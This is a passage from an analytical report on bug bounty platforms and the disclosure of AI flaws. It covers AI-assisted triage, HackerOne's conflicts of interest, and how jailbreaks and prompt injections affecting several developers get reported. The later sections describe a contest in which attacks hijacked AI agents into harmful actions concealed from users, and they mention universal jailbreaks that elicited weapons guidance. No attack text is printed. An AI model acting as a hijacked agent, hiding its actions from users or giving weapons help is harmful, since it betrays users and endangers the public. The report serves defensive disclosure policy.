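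HackerOne's steady 25% and curl's fall to 5% can both be right, since an average over thousands of programs can stay steady while some of them do worse. Lee (2026), HackerOne's vice president of operations, acknowledges in *Navigating the AI Wave* that public programs and those covering open-source code had the largest increases. Elastic's program received more than 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined, and Elastic says the proportion of useful ones fell. Checking all of these reports at 30 to 60 minutes each would take about 700 to 1,400 hours.

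HackerOne's statements have also varied. In McKinsey's *HackerOne CEO Kara Sprague on how AI is reshaping cybersecurity*, Sprague said the company was not seeing slop. In July, Sprague wrote that low-quality submissions were rising fast and that some programs were "drowning" in them.

Fixing vulnerabilities has become a bottleneck too. According to HackerOne's 2026 report, the average time to resolve a valid report fell from 135 days to 62 over two years, yet the number of open valid reports rose 131%. Better triage alone can add to this backlog by sending engineers more work.

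### The filters and whom they exclude

Reputation thresholds are the simplest filter for a company to adopt. HackerOne gives researchers a score called Signal, based on the quality of their past reports. Node.js, an open-source system for running JavaScript, received more than 30 reports between December 15 and January 15 and began requiring a Signal of at least 1.0. It initially let newcomers send a few reports, but since February 19, researchers without a score have had to contact the security team through a chat service, according to Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026). GitHub, by contrast, allows newcomers up to four initial submissions.

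A reputation threshold discourages careless reporting, but it filters reports by the sender's record rather than their quality. This is a particular problem for AI flaws, because a lawyer who notices that a model gives dangerous legal advice, or a chemist who can tell when an answer is dangerous, may have no record of finding software vulnerabilities. HackerOne also now requires identity checks before anyone can submit to a paid program. These checks make it harder to evade a ban with a new account, but they exclude people who lack suitable documents or have good reason to stay anonymous. Those people can still submit to unpaid programs.

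A refundable deposit would charge for bad reports directly. Suppose a program pays $500 for a valid report and keeps a $30 deposit for an invalid one. Someone whose reports are valid 2% of the time would lose an average of about $19 per report (0.02 × $500 − 0.98 × $30), while someone who is right half the time would gain an average of $235. The deposit would stop people from submitting guesses, at little cost to competent researchers.

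A $30 deposit is a lot of money in some countries, and some people cannot easily pay online. If the company kept the deposits from rejected reports, it would have an incentive to reject valid ones, so the money should go to someone else, such as a charity. Deposits would be a very poor fit for an unpaid program like curl's, because a volunteer could lose money and never gain any.

Requiring proof is fairer because it tests the report itself. GitHub began asking for a working demonstration in May 2026, before it split its program. The requirement excludes people who notice a serious problem but lack the skill to exploit it or cannot demonstrate it safely. It also limits the number of reports less than it once did. Stenberg says producing a demonstration used to be a complicated part of a reporter's work but now takes "a prompt or two".

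Invitation-only programs probably reduce the number of reports the most, but they exclude everyone the company does not already know or want, including critics, and often require secrecy. A company can reduce the harm by keeping a public program through which researchers can earn an invitation, as GitHub does, as long as it still reads the public reports promptly.

### When an automated triager is wrong

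Automated triage keeps a program open to everyone but uses software to select which reports get human attention. By November 2026, HackerOne's AI agents were processing nearly half of all reports and automatically closing those they classified as clear spam, duplicates or otherwise ineligible. Lee says the agents match or beat human analysts on these simpler decisions, but gives no error rate.

Elastic built its own system using Anthropic's Claude. One AI process assesses each report, and another challenges its conclusion. If a test seems worthwhile, the system tries to reproduce the attack on a temporary computer that shuts down after 30 minutes. Processing a typical report costs about $2. An Elastic employee makes the final decision, because the company is not comfortable letting AI close reports by itself. But Elastic's system receives only reports that HackerOne's AI has already passed,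 so Elastic's staff may never look at a report that was wrongly stopped there.

Elastic's system agreed with the human decision on 85% of 764 old reports. Software that rejected every report would match that rate in a program where only 15% of reports were valid. Elastic's system is clearly better than that, since in an earlier test humans had accepted 68% of the reports it recommended accepting. Elastic does not give the share of valid reports that its system rejects, which matters more to researchers than the agreement rate.

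AI systems may also make the same mistakes as each other. Sprague warns that a model checking its own work tends to agree with itself. HackerOne's triage assistant also uses Claude, according to Anthropic's *HackerOne’s Hai accelerates vulnerability validation by 75% with Claude*. Claude might therefore help write a report, judge it for HackerOne and judge it again for Elastic, so human review matters most when the models agree.

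A wrong rejection can cost the researcher a reward and leave the company's users exposed. On HackerOne, a person reviews an automatic closure if the researcher comments on it, and the company can reopen any report. These remedies help, but only if the researcher objects or the company checks. An experienced researcher will probably object, but a newcomer may assume that the software was right.

It is less clear who is responsible when software wrongly closes a report. In HackerOne's survey of 111 security leaders, 39% said that the chief information security officer takes the blame when AI gets a security decision wrong, and only 10% of organizations had a formal framework for deciding who is responsible. Under HackerOne's terms, researchers must take claims about a company's conduct to that company, but HackerOne itself closes reports automatically. HackerOne chooses the software and sets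 its confidence threshold, so it should answer for wrongful closures, while the company should answer for ignoring an appeal.

HackerOne could act on this responsibility by having people recheck a random sample of the reports its software closes and publishing the results. If they rechecked 300 and found no mistakes, the error rate would very likely be below 1%. Customers or outside experts should do some of the checking, since HackerOne saves money when its software closes a report.

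### Whether AI will replace the platforms

Gunter Ollmann argues in SC Media's *The bug bounty middlemen are dying off* that bug bounty platforms can't survive. He expects companies to buy AI testing tools that catch most bugs before outsiders can report them. He also argues that validating a difficult report reduces a platform's profit, which pressures platforms to reject or underrate reports. He recommends testing by vetted experts with AI tools instead. Cobalt, where he is chief technology officer, sells that service.

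Ollmann's point about profit is plausible. AWS Marketplace lists AI-assisted triage and validation as part of HackerOne's fixed subscription, so extra reports raise HackerOne's costs but not that fee. But a customer who discovers that HackerOne rejected a serious vulnerability may not renew, and he gives no figures for how often this happens.

Sprague thinks AI makes the crowd of human researchers more valuable, because models with similar training tend to miss the same things, while people with different backgrounds try different attacks. Sprague's example is a refund process that someone can abuse even though no single piece of code is faulty. HackerOne sells access to that crowd, so it has a financial interest in this view. Its rising payouts are weak evidence for the view. They show that companies still pay for findings, but they include payments for findings that people made with AI.

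XBOW, one of the best-known AI testers, made its name on HackerOne. Its tool reported 285 vulnerabilities and reached the top of the platform's US leaderboard, according to NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*. XBOW had a commercial reason to seek the ranking, since it publicly demonstrated a product that XBOW could sell directly to companies. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who leads XBOW, credits the tool's success to checking findings with conventional software instead of relying on a language model to judge them.

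Curl's experience with Anthropic's free scanner for open-source software supports parts of both arguments. In September, the scanner led to the discovery of the high-severity flaw without a bounty. On November 5, it sent curl 45 more reports of supposed vulnerabilities. Curl's maintainers confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs. The remaining report was wrong, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it described. Anthropic has a stake on both sides because it sells models to companies that look for flaws and to HackerOne, which checks the reports.

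Scanners will probably take over much of the routine work that platforms now pay researchers to do, though a bounty would still give would-be attackers a reason to report what they find. To measure how much outside researchers still add, a company could scan its software with the best available AI tools, fix the vulnerabilities it finds, and then open a bounty on the same version. If outsiders using their own tools still found serious vulnerabilities, that would be much better evidence for Sprague's view than rising payouts.

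## Conflicts of interest: the Uber payment, insider theft and researchers' data

A customer that distrusts a bug bounty platform can switch to another. Researchers, regulators and the people whose data is at risk have less influence and see little of what the platform does. Three episodes involving HackerOne raised the question of whether they could trust it. In 2016, Uber used its bounty program to pay people who had stolen data. In 2022, a HackerOne employee tried to collect bounties on other people's reports. In 2026, researchers suspected HackerOne of using their reports to build products that would compete with them.

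### Uber's $100,000 payment

In 2014, a hacker found a login key for Uber's cloud storage in public code on GitHub and used it to download data about tens of thousands of drivers. The FTC began investigating Uber's data security. In April 2015, Uber hired Joseph Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor, as chief security officer. He later testified to the FTC about encryption and other subjects.

In October 2016, intruders got into Uber's private GitHub account, found the same kind of key and downloaded the names and driver's license numbers of about 600,000 people. Judge McKeown's appeals court opinion in *USA v. Sullivan* (2025) describes how Sullivan and other Uber staff tracked down the intruders and pressed them to sign non-disclosure agreements. The agreements described the theft as research under the bounty program and did not mention that the intruders had downloaded Uber's data. The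 intruders agreed to delete the data, and Uber paid them $100,000, in Bitcoin according to JD Supra. They signed first with pseudonyms, then again with their real names after Uber had investigated further.

Sullivan told Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, about the agreements, but not its general counsel. He also approved new statements to the FTC that Uber's stored data was encrypted, although the intruders had found unencrypted data. In 2017, he told Kalanick's successor, Dara Khosrowshahi, that nobody had downloaded any data. When Khosrowshahi learned the truth, he fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach, more than a year after it happened. The FTC withdrew its acceptance of a settlement with Uber and prepared a new one with more reporting duties.

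One of the intruders, Vasile Mereacre, pleaded guilty in 2019 to violating the CFAA. A jury later convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision, which means concealing someone else's felony. Prosecutors wanted a prison sentence, but the trial judge gave him probation. The appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025 and refused to rehear the case that November. In June 2026 the Supreme Court declined his request to review the jury instructions on obstruction, according to MLex's *Former Uber security officer denied US high court review of conviction* (2026).

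It is unclear what HackerOne, which hosted Uber's program, knew about the theft, and McKeown's opinion does not mention the company. But the size of the payment alone was a warning sign. Sullivan's lawyers, Swaminathan, Waldman and Cariello (2026), report in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that Uber's program fixed more than 160 flaws and paid over $345,000 in its first 100 days as a public program. That is an average of about $2,200 per flaw, and the intruders got roughly 46 times that.

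### Where a bounty becomes a payment for silence

Sullivan's lawyers argued that Uber had used its program as intended. The program invited "anybody on the internet" to report vulnerabilities, let Uber set the payment and required confidentiality. Another 31 employees knew about the incident, including two in-house lawyers, one of whom managed the FTC case. The FTC knew that the program existed but had never asked about the reports. Sullivan's lawyers also quoted the trial judge, who called the payment and the agreements "part of the ability to solve the problem".

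Some of this is persuasive. A company whose data has been stolen has good reason to want the thieves to delete it, and a non-disclosure agreement doesn't by itself make a payment improper. Many private programs require such agreements, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's jailbreak bounties.

But the intruders had no permission when they entered Uber's systems, and McKeown held that Uber could not grant it afterwards. Liability under the CFAA depends on whether someone had authorization at the moment of access. If a later agreement could change that, McKeown reasoned, a company could also withdraw a researcher's permission after the fact and make honest testing a crime. Thieves could also demand immunity along with a ransom.

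This reasoning helps researchers who rely on a safe harbor, because it supports HackerOne's view that a company cannot withdraw one retroactively. But the court did not decide whether a bounty program can authorize access in advance, which is what researchers most need to know.

Advance permission helps distinguish research from theft, but paying an authorized researcher for silence can still be improper, depending on what the secrecy hides and from whom. If a researcher with permission to test Uber's systems had found the key, opened one record to confirm that it worked, and reported it, Uber could have paid $10,000 and asked for silence until it replaced the key. That secrecy would have protected drivers. In the real case, secrecy kept drivers from learning that someone had copied their license numbers, and kept the FTC from learning that a problem it was already investigating had happened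 again.

Uber could have paid for the deletion and told the FTC the same week. A good rule would let either party to a bounty's non-disclosure agreement inform regulators, and would prevent the agreement from delaying any notice the company owes to the people affected. The agreement could still keep the technical details secret.

Nobody outside Uber and its contractors could easily have uncovered the payment at the time. A researcher or an AI developer looking at the program page would have seen only that Uber invited reports and paid for them. The FTC could have demanded records of unusually large bounties, but it would first have needed a reason to look for a data breach there.

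A platform is better placed to notice such a payment. HackerOne could question any reward far above a program's published maximum and require the customer to state in writing whether the recipient had taken personal data. A customer could lie, but investigators could later find the false statement. HackerOne's identity checks should also now let it identify a recipient who signs an agreement under a pseudonym.

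### The employee who copied researchers' reports

On June 22, 2022, a customer asked HackerOne to investigate a suspicious report that had arrived outside the platform. The report resembled one the customer had already received through HackerOne. Researchers often find the same flaw independently, but the customer doubted that this was a coincidence, according to The Stack.

A HackerOne employee used a false identity to contact seven customers about vulnerabilities that researchers had already reported, hoping to collect additional bounties, and some of the customers paid. The employee had been able to read reports since April 4 in order to triage them for several customers, according to The Hacker News' *HackerOne Bug Bounty* (2022). HackerOne identified the employee in less than 24 hours and cut off the person's access.

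Payment providers helped HackerOne trace the money, and HackerOne locked the employee's laptop remotely, according to TechRadar's *HackerOne employee stole bug reports and collected the bounties*. HackerOne fired the employee on June 30 and published an account of the incident the next day.

After a customer alerted it, HackerOne found the culprit within a day, but its own monitoring had missed the theft for up to 11 weeks.

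A more careful thief might have escaped for longer. If each customer has a 20% chance of recognizing a copied report, the chance that at least one of seven does so is

1 − 0.8⁷ = 79%

If the thief approaches only one customer, the chance is 20%. These odds are invented, but customers are clearly more likely to catch a thief who steals often. They may be less likely to notice theft now that AI tools lead more researchers to the same flaws, because a copied report looks less suspicious when genuine duplicates are common.

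According to Makologics, HackerOne told affected customers which reports the employee had opened and when, and said it had found several areas to improve. Its published *Policies* now include an Employee Participation Policy for staff who want to hunt for bounties in customers' programs. HackerOne says the policy prevents conflicts of interest arising from access to confidential information. The policy mainly helps with employees who take part openly, because someone willing to use a false name and contact customers outside the platform would probably ignore it.

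Technical limits would do more. Two HackerOne product managers write in *Responsible AI at HackerOne* (Singh and Prins, 2026) that the company gives its AI agents only the data they need for a task and logs their actions. The same restrictions would be sensible for human analysts, although they could not stop an analyst from copying an assigned report. To catch that, HackerOne could agree with some customers to place fake reports in the triage queue. If someone then emailed a customer about one of the invented flaws, HackerOne and the customer would know that somebody had leaked it.

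Customers could compare the two reports, but the researchers whose work the employee copied had no record of who had opened their reports and no way to see what customers received elsewhere. HackerOne could give researchers an access log for their own reports, with staff names replaced by numbers.

An AI developer would have more to lose from a similar theft if the report contained a working universal jailbreak, because the thief could sell the jailbreak before the developer fixed the weakness. Before sending such reports through a platform, a developer should ask how many of the platform's staff can read them, then have an independent auditor check the answer.

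Regulators and the public had to rely mostly on HackerOne's account, including its belief that no one had exploited the stolen vulnerabilities and that the thefts had not affected bounty decisions. The account is more credible because the company promptly disclosed something embarrassing. A full log reviewed by an outsider would have been better evidence.

### Who may learn from researchers' reports

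The third dispute began when HackerOne launched Agentic PTaaS, a penetration testing service that combines AI agents with human experts. Researchers asked whether HackerOne had trained the agents on their bounty reports. According to SC Media, Sprague replied that the company does not train generative AI on researchers' submissions or customers' confidential data, either itself or through other companies.

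The question came up again with another product, Continuous Testing, which HackerOne had advertised as trained on "12+ years of real-world vulnerability data" and the customer's own past bounty findings. Joel Margolis, a bounty researcher since 2017, complained that the company's founders withdrew the claim only after researchers objected, according to the security newsletter tl;dr sec (*Hugging Face Technical Report, AWSHound, OWASP Agentic Skills Top 10*).

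The researchers had a financial reason to worry. Suppose a researcher invents an attack that would earn $2,000 at each of ten companies. If a platform uses the first report to train a product that finds the same weakness at the other nine, the researcher could lose $18,000 in future bounties. The platform would make money from the method without paying its inventor.

HackerOne answers by distinguishing between training a model on a report and giving it the report as context. Training changes the model, so what it learns can affect later work for other customers. Using a report as context for one task, such as checking whether it is a duplicate, does not change the model. Singh and Prins say that HackerOne uses researchers' submissions as context but does not use confidential reports to train or otherwise improve generative models. They say its AI suppliers, Amazon and Anthropic, must not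 keep the data or train on it either.

This is a reasonable explanation for automated triage. The newsletter's author thought Margolis was wrong to suspect the triage agent, since an ordinary language model can triage reports without special training. But the author thought it would be illogical for platforms not to use their unusual data to build testing agents, because rivals might otherwise put them out of business.

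HackerOne's contracts did little to calm the dispute. The table compares HackerOne's general terms (2024), its researcher terms (2025), and two documents that took effect on May 11, 2026: its new researcher terms and its *Customer Artificial Intelligence (AI) Terms and Conditions* (2026).

| Document | What HackerOne may do |
|---|---|
| General terms, July 2024 | Use confidential information to improve its services, for example "to train AI models", if it does not reveal the information to unauthorized people |
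| Researcher terms, March 2025 | Use reports to provide its services and, within the confidentiality rules, improve them |
| Researcher terms, May 2026 | Use reports for "our business purposes", including developing products |
| Customer AI terms, May 2026 | Train generative AI on customers' data only with their consent, but train other kinds of machine learning to provide and improve its services |

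Before May 2026, HackerOne's terms allowed the AI training that Sprague said the company did not do. Sprague's denial could be an accurate description of the company's practice, but researchers had no contractual promise that the practice would continue.

In its May 2026 terms, HackerOne made such a promise to customers but not to researchers. It also removed the direct reference to confidentiality from the license over researchers' reports, although the general terms still apply. The new terms refer researchers to HackerOne's online documentation for details of how it uses AI, and that documentation is easier to change than a contract.

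That documentation, HackerOne's *Hai Security & Trust*, does say that the company's AI system does not train generative models on researchers' data. It adds that any future training of language models on confidential customer data would require the customer's permission, but it does not mention asking the researcher who wrote a report. The AI terms define customer data broadly enough that it might include a researcher's report, in which case a customer could consent to training on the researcher's work.

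The promise also covers only generative AI, and HackerOne says it has used other machine learning models to classify vulnerabilities for many years. The CyberSec Guru's *What Happened to HackerOne?* reports that the company bases its testing methods on expert-written frameworks that draw on industry standards and the experience of its researcher community. A product can therefore benefit from years of bounty reports even if no language model has trained on them. This is less objectionable than copying confidential reports, since people in any profession learn from their work, but researchers can still fairly ask who profits.

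Researchers can't easily check HackerOne's promise. A researcher could put an invented phrase in a report and later see whether HackerOne's AI repeats it. Finding the phrase would be strong evidence of a problem, but not finding it would prove little, because a model can learn a method without memorizing the words.

An AI developer has more bargaining power and can ask for an audit of training records before signing a contract. It may have a particular reason to do so if it competes with Anthropic, which is both a customer and a supplier of HackerOne. HackerOne's documentation says that its models read reports inside its own infrastructure, while Singh and Prins say this happens in its AI suppliers' systems. Both accounts may describe the same private service on Amazon's cloud, but a competitor should ask who controls the computers and the logs.

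The FTC could demand the same records if it suspected that HackerOne's public statements were deceptive. A private lawsuit would be much less promising because the 2024 general terms limit HackerOne's total liability to a researcher to $1,000, require lawsuits to take place in Delaware and prohibit class actions where the law allows. For a customer, the limit is what it owes HackerOne for 12 months of service, which would be $500,000 at the AWS list price.

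HackerOne could settle much of the argument by promising in its researcher terms not to train generative AI on a report without its author's consent. If it already follows that practice, it would have to change little. An outside auditor could then check the company's training records against the promise each year and publish the result.

### Appeals against a rejected report

A researcher whose report is rejected can ask HackerOne to mediate. According to HackerOne's *Hacker Mediation*, the platform accepts requests when a company's decision conflicts with industry standards or when the company breaks a promise on its program page. For example, a company might remove a website from the scope after receiving a report about it, or pay less than the stated minimum bounty without explanation.

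A mediation request triggers an email asking the company to try to settle the dispute within three business days. If that fails, HackerOne reviews the report and decides how far to take the matter. If it thinks the researcher has a good case, its customer success staff may urge the company to reconsider. The mediators have technical backgrounds, and where HackerOne handles triage, they can have its analysts correct a report, according to HackerOne's *Navigating Hacker Mediations*.

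Mediation can resolve honest mistakes with little effort. But in some cases HackerOne is reviewing its own triage, and in others it has to press a paying customer to change its mind. HackerOne said in an older version of *Hacker Mediation* that it could not "override a security team's assessment", and its current guide still refers to encouraging a favorable outcome.

Researchers need a Signal score above zero to use HackerOne's mediation service, so newcomers without a score are excluded, as are people whose past reports have mostly failed. HackerOne used to require a Signal of at least 1.0 and 200 reputation points. The looser rule still excludes the people least likely to know how to challenge a rejection. HackerOne also will not mediate over a report that closed more than three months earlier, and it offers only limited help with programs that do not buy its triage service.

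HackerOne can sometimes pay a researcher itself, through its Make It Right Fund, for reports that it believes were handled incorrectly. This lets it correct an unfair result without the customer's agreement. However, HackerOne alone decides who gets the money, and a payment does not make the customer fix the vulnerability or change the rating.

Researchers who ask the company again may be sent back to HackerOne. GitLab's *Redirecting bug bounty / vulnerability report disputes to HackerOne (reply template)* tells support staff to direct unhappy researchers to their HackerOne report, where they can request mediation. The support team offers no second review. GitLab's security team can still reconsider, but a researcher who has already argued with that team can't reach anyone independent at GitLab through this route.

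HackerOne's mediation guides describe no appeal to anyone outside the platform. A researcher can go to court or complain to the FTC, but neither is a realistic way to recover a $2,000 bounty. Publicizing the dispute might put pressure on the company, but it could break the program's confidentiality rules. HackerOne's mediation service handles disagreements between researchers and customers, so it was of no use in the dispute over AI training, where HackerOne itself was the other party.

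Customers have a dashboard that shows trends in the mediation requests their programs receive. In *Meeting the Mediation Team at H1-702*, HackerOne said it aimed to publish information about how often researchers succeed, but its current guides give no success rate. If researchers could see how often each program's decisions changed after mediation, and how many requests it had received, they could avoid companies that repeatedly made the same mistake. However, a high rate of changed decisions might also mean that the company was unusually willing to correct itself.

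HackerOne could let researchers appeal serious disputes to a small outside panel chosen jointly by customers and researchers, for a fee that it refunds if the researcher wins. The panel would need access to the full report and the power to order payment up to the program's published maximum. It could decide whether the company had followed its own rules, since HackerOne and its customer both have a stake in the answer. It should not decide when a company must fix or publish a dangerous flaw, because those decisions affect people outside the dispute.

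## Reporting a flaw that affects several AI developers

A bounty program takes reports for one company, but an attack on that company's model may also work on its competitors' models. A public contest held in late 2025 by Gray Swan, an AI security company, shows how often this happens with prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models from nine developers. In most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and hide it from the user. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

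Dziemian and colleagues then repeated 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten weaker models seldom worked on stronger ones, and almost none of those that had beaten Alibaba's much weaker Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. The developer with the best defenses is therefore likely to receive the reports that its competitors most need.

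Forty-four attacks are a small sample, and the 44% figure has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Participants could also adapt a successful attack on one model to another, which may make transfer look more common than it is. But these rates are high, given that an attack did not always work again even on the model where it first succeeded.

The evidence on jailbreaks is less systematic. 0DIN, a bounty program run by Mozilla, lists 31 disclosures in its public index, 29 of which affect more than one model. 0DIN chooses what to buy and publish, so the index does not show what share of all jailbreaks work on more than one model. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, calls universal jailbreaks "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs". That is sometimes too strong, because a universal jailbreak can work on every request to one model and fail on all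 the others.

### One jailbreak, four reports

A researcher might find a prompt that makes Claude, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok give detailed help with a biological weapon. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe the routes for reporting such a prompt, based on their experience of finding jailbreaks.

| Developer | Where the report goes | Main obstacle |
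|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Private bounty on HackerOne | The researcher must apply, be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement |
| OpenAI | Private biology bounty | The same |
| Google | Feedback buttons or a legal complaint form in the product | Neither has a place to explain the method, and neither promises a response |
| SpaceXAI | A safety email address | The bounty program does not cover model flaws |

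The researcher has to send four reports, complete two applications and sign two non-disclosure agreements. These totals exclude reports to governments and to companies that have built products on the four models. In its old disclosure policy, Anthropic asked researchers to report separately to each affected organization.

An accepted report to Anthropic or OpenAI could earn tens of thousands of dollars, while the reports to Google and SpaceXAI would probably earn nothing and may not get an answer. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

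Researchers outside the private bounties can email such a jailbreak to Anthropic, which invites these reports, but they cannot be sure of a reward, a reply or legal protection. Barton-Cooper and Gleave slightly overstate the problem when they say that these researchers have nowhere safe to report it directly to developers.

The order of the reports matters too. Someone who reports to Anthropic or OpenAI first might break the non-disclosure agreement by later warning Google, although Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider the legal position ambiguous. A researcher who has not signed anything could tell Google and SpaceXAI first, but would then lose any reward from 0DIN, which pays only for unreported flaws.

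Anthropic offers better terms in its program for cyber jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5. The program pays nothing, but anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers may tell other affected developers about a flaw, and may publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic is more open about cyber jailbreaks because of government pressure after the Fable 5 dispute. The greater danger of biological weapons is at least part of a good reason to keep biological jailbreaks from the public, but it does not justify keeping them from another developer whose model gives the same dangerous answers.

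Developers could pass the reports on themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged an agreement to share information among its members, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the agreement. *FLARE-AI* found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors.

A developer may not want to reveal a weakness to a rival, and it gets no direct benefit from helping the rival fix its model. It may also fear creating a record that could later support a negligence suit against it. These are reasons to let the researcher or an independent organization warn the other developers.

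### How FLARE-AI routes a report

Much of the current work on this problem goes back to *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre, Klyman and many others. It recommended standardized flaw reports, disclosure programs at AI developers and legal protection for outside testers. It also proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center that would send each report to everyone affected, as Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) explains.

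FLARE-AI, which Longpre and a partly overlapping team released in July 2026, provides software for the reports and the routing, but not the staffed center. To design it, the team compared 12 existing reporting systems from AI developers, security organizations and public databases of AI failures. Three allowed anonymous reports, nine had a way to publish reports, and eight had a process for coordinating with other organizations.

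The eight systems with a process for sharing reports include some run by or for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but having such a process does not mean that a company uses it to warn competitors. The number that allow anonymity may have fallen from three. One of the three was Anthropic's form on HackerOne, and Anthropic has since replaced its unpaid disclosure program with a paid one, for which HackerOne requires identity checks.

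The forms also differed in length. OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd had seven fields, while one from MITRE, a US nonprofit research organization, had 53. A researcher could not submit the same report to every organization, because each wanted different details and classified harms differently.

Between June and August 2025, the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. Fourteen were academics, nine worked for AI developers, and three worked for bug bounty platforms (two at HackerOne and one at Bugcrowd). The platform staff wanted reports that software could read and sort. Researchers mostly wanted short forms, while the people receiving the reports wanted more detail.

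FLARE-AI's form tries to satisfy both groups in eight steps. The reporter begins with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intentions use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

If the third answer is yes, the form stops the normal process and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because possessing or sending such material may be illegal even as evidence. The first two answers determine which of four kinds of report the person will write. For example, a jailbreak that nobody has misused yet would lead to a vulnerability report, since FLARE-AI uses "vulnerability" broadly.

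In the second step, the reporter enters contact details and the affected systems. The form then collects information such as a description of the flaw, its likely harm, the evidence and any plans for publication. It shows only the questions that are relevant to earlier answers. Six fields are required, and a detailed report can have up to 30.

In the eighth step, the reporter downloads the report and chooses who should receive it. The software suggests developers, security agencies and databases based on the earlier answers. It can also convert the report into the formats that different recipients use. FLARE-AI keeps no central copy, which makes it a less attractive target for thieves, although every recipient has a copy to protect.

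FLARE-AI could let the researcher with the four-model jailbreak file one report instead of four. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, say that notifying a dozen organizations separately could take a day or more. At $50 an hour, eight hours of that unpaid work would be worth $400. FLARE-AI saves most of that work, but it does not release a researcher from a non-disclosure agreement or make a company accept jailbreak reports.

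*FLARE-AI* describes sending reports automatically to dozens of organizations, but at launch the system was a demo that delivered them to only a few. Neither the paper nor Zhu and colleagues give the number of reports filed through the system, or an example of a flaw that a developer fixed as a result.

Security researchers tried early versions of the form with real flaws they had already found, and their feedback is the main evidence from users. They pointed out confusing terms and missing options, which the team fixed. This is reasonable evidence that the form became easier to use, but it cannot show whether FLARE-AI gets flaws fixed faster.

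Worthless reports waste more time when they are easy to send to many organizations. If 12 recipients each spend 30 minutes on the same worthless AI-written report, they lose six hours in total. Researchers warned the team that near-identical reports could flood the system, and suggested using software to detect reports with similar meaning. Having one trusted organization check each report before the others receive it would be even more efficient.

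### Who can warn several developers

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, already coordinates repairs and publication when a software vulnerability affects several companies. It has taken reports since 1988. FLARE-AI can send reports to CERT/CC's case management system, VINCE.

CERT/CC and the institute's AI security team then review the report and, if it warrants action, contact the affected developers, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. They can also alert companies that have built the faulty model into their own products, including companies the researcher may not know about. CERT/CC can issue CVE numbers and publish notices for security vulnerabilities, but this system is less suited to a jailbreak that only produces dangerous text.

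Through 0DIN, Mozilla pays researchers for reporting flaws and coordinates with the affected developers. 0DIN's *Program Scope* lists 41 models and products from 14 organizations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A researcher can therefore report a jailbreak that affects several of them once, even if a developer's own bounty program excludes jailbreaks.

0DIN's rewards are small, though. Its scope page lists $500 to $1,000 for a jailbreak, although its terms, updated in October 2026, allow up to $5,000 for a high-severity one. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a universal biology jailbreak, so a researcher with access to both programs has a strong financial reason to report the flaw only to Anthropic.

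0DIN pays more for duplicate reports than most bug bounty programs do. For a low-severity flaw, the first person to report it gets the full reward, the second gets 50% of that amount and the third gets 20%. For more serious flaws, people who report the same flaw within seven days share the bounty.

0DIN tries to validate a report within two weeks, and warns the developer only after agreeing on a contract with the researcher. It then sends the developer an overview, and the developer can opt in to receive the full report. If 0DIN and the researcher cannot agree on a contract, 0DIN's terms do not provide for a warning.

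0DIN also sells a scanner and information about new attacks, and advertises tests based on exploits that researchers have validated. It depends less than HackerOne does on keeping the reported developer happy, but it has its own commercial interest in collecting attacks. Researchers should ask 0DIN how their reports will contribute to its products, as HackerOne's customers should ask HackerOne.

AI developers and the UK government's AI Security Institute jointly sponsor Gray Swan's contests, which can pay for research that no single developer would buy. Suppose that finding an attack takes $50,000 of work and that reporting it would save each of five developers $20,000. None of them would pay the full cost alone, but together they would save $100,000.

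Joint funding has grown. The contest in late 2025 had $40,000 in prizes, and in October 2026 Gray Swan announced a $300,000 challenge with leading AI labs in its *Latest News*. Reflection and other AI developers are also sponsoring a three-week Gray Swan bounty for prompt injections against agents as people actually use them, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

The 2025 contest's rules for sharing results were less suited to flaws that affect several developers. Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The UK institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, received everything. Anthropic therefore received the 44 attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, but OpenAI and Google did not, even though many of those attacks also worked on their models.

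Developers can ask to have a model tested against the full collection. This would show how vulnerable the model is, but they would also need details of the attacks to fix it. A better rule would be to send each successful attack to every sponsor whose model it succeeds against in the repeat tests, since Dziemian and colleagues have already run them.

| Intermediary | Who pays the researcher | Who receives the full report | Who decides on publication |
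|---|---|---|---|
| FLARE-AI | Nobody | Organizations the researcher chooses, if they are connected | The researcher, subject to any agreements |
| CERT/CC | Nobody | CERT/CC, which contacts affected companies | CERT/CC coordinates it with those involved |
| 0DIN | Mozilla | 0DIN, and developers that opt in | 0DIN |
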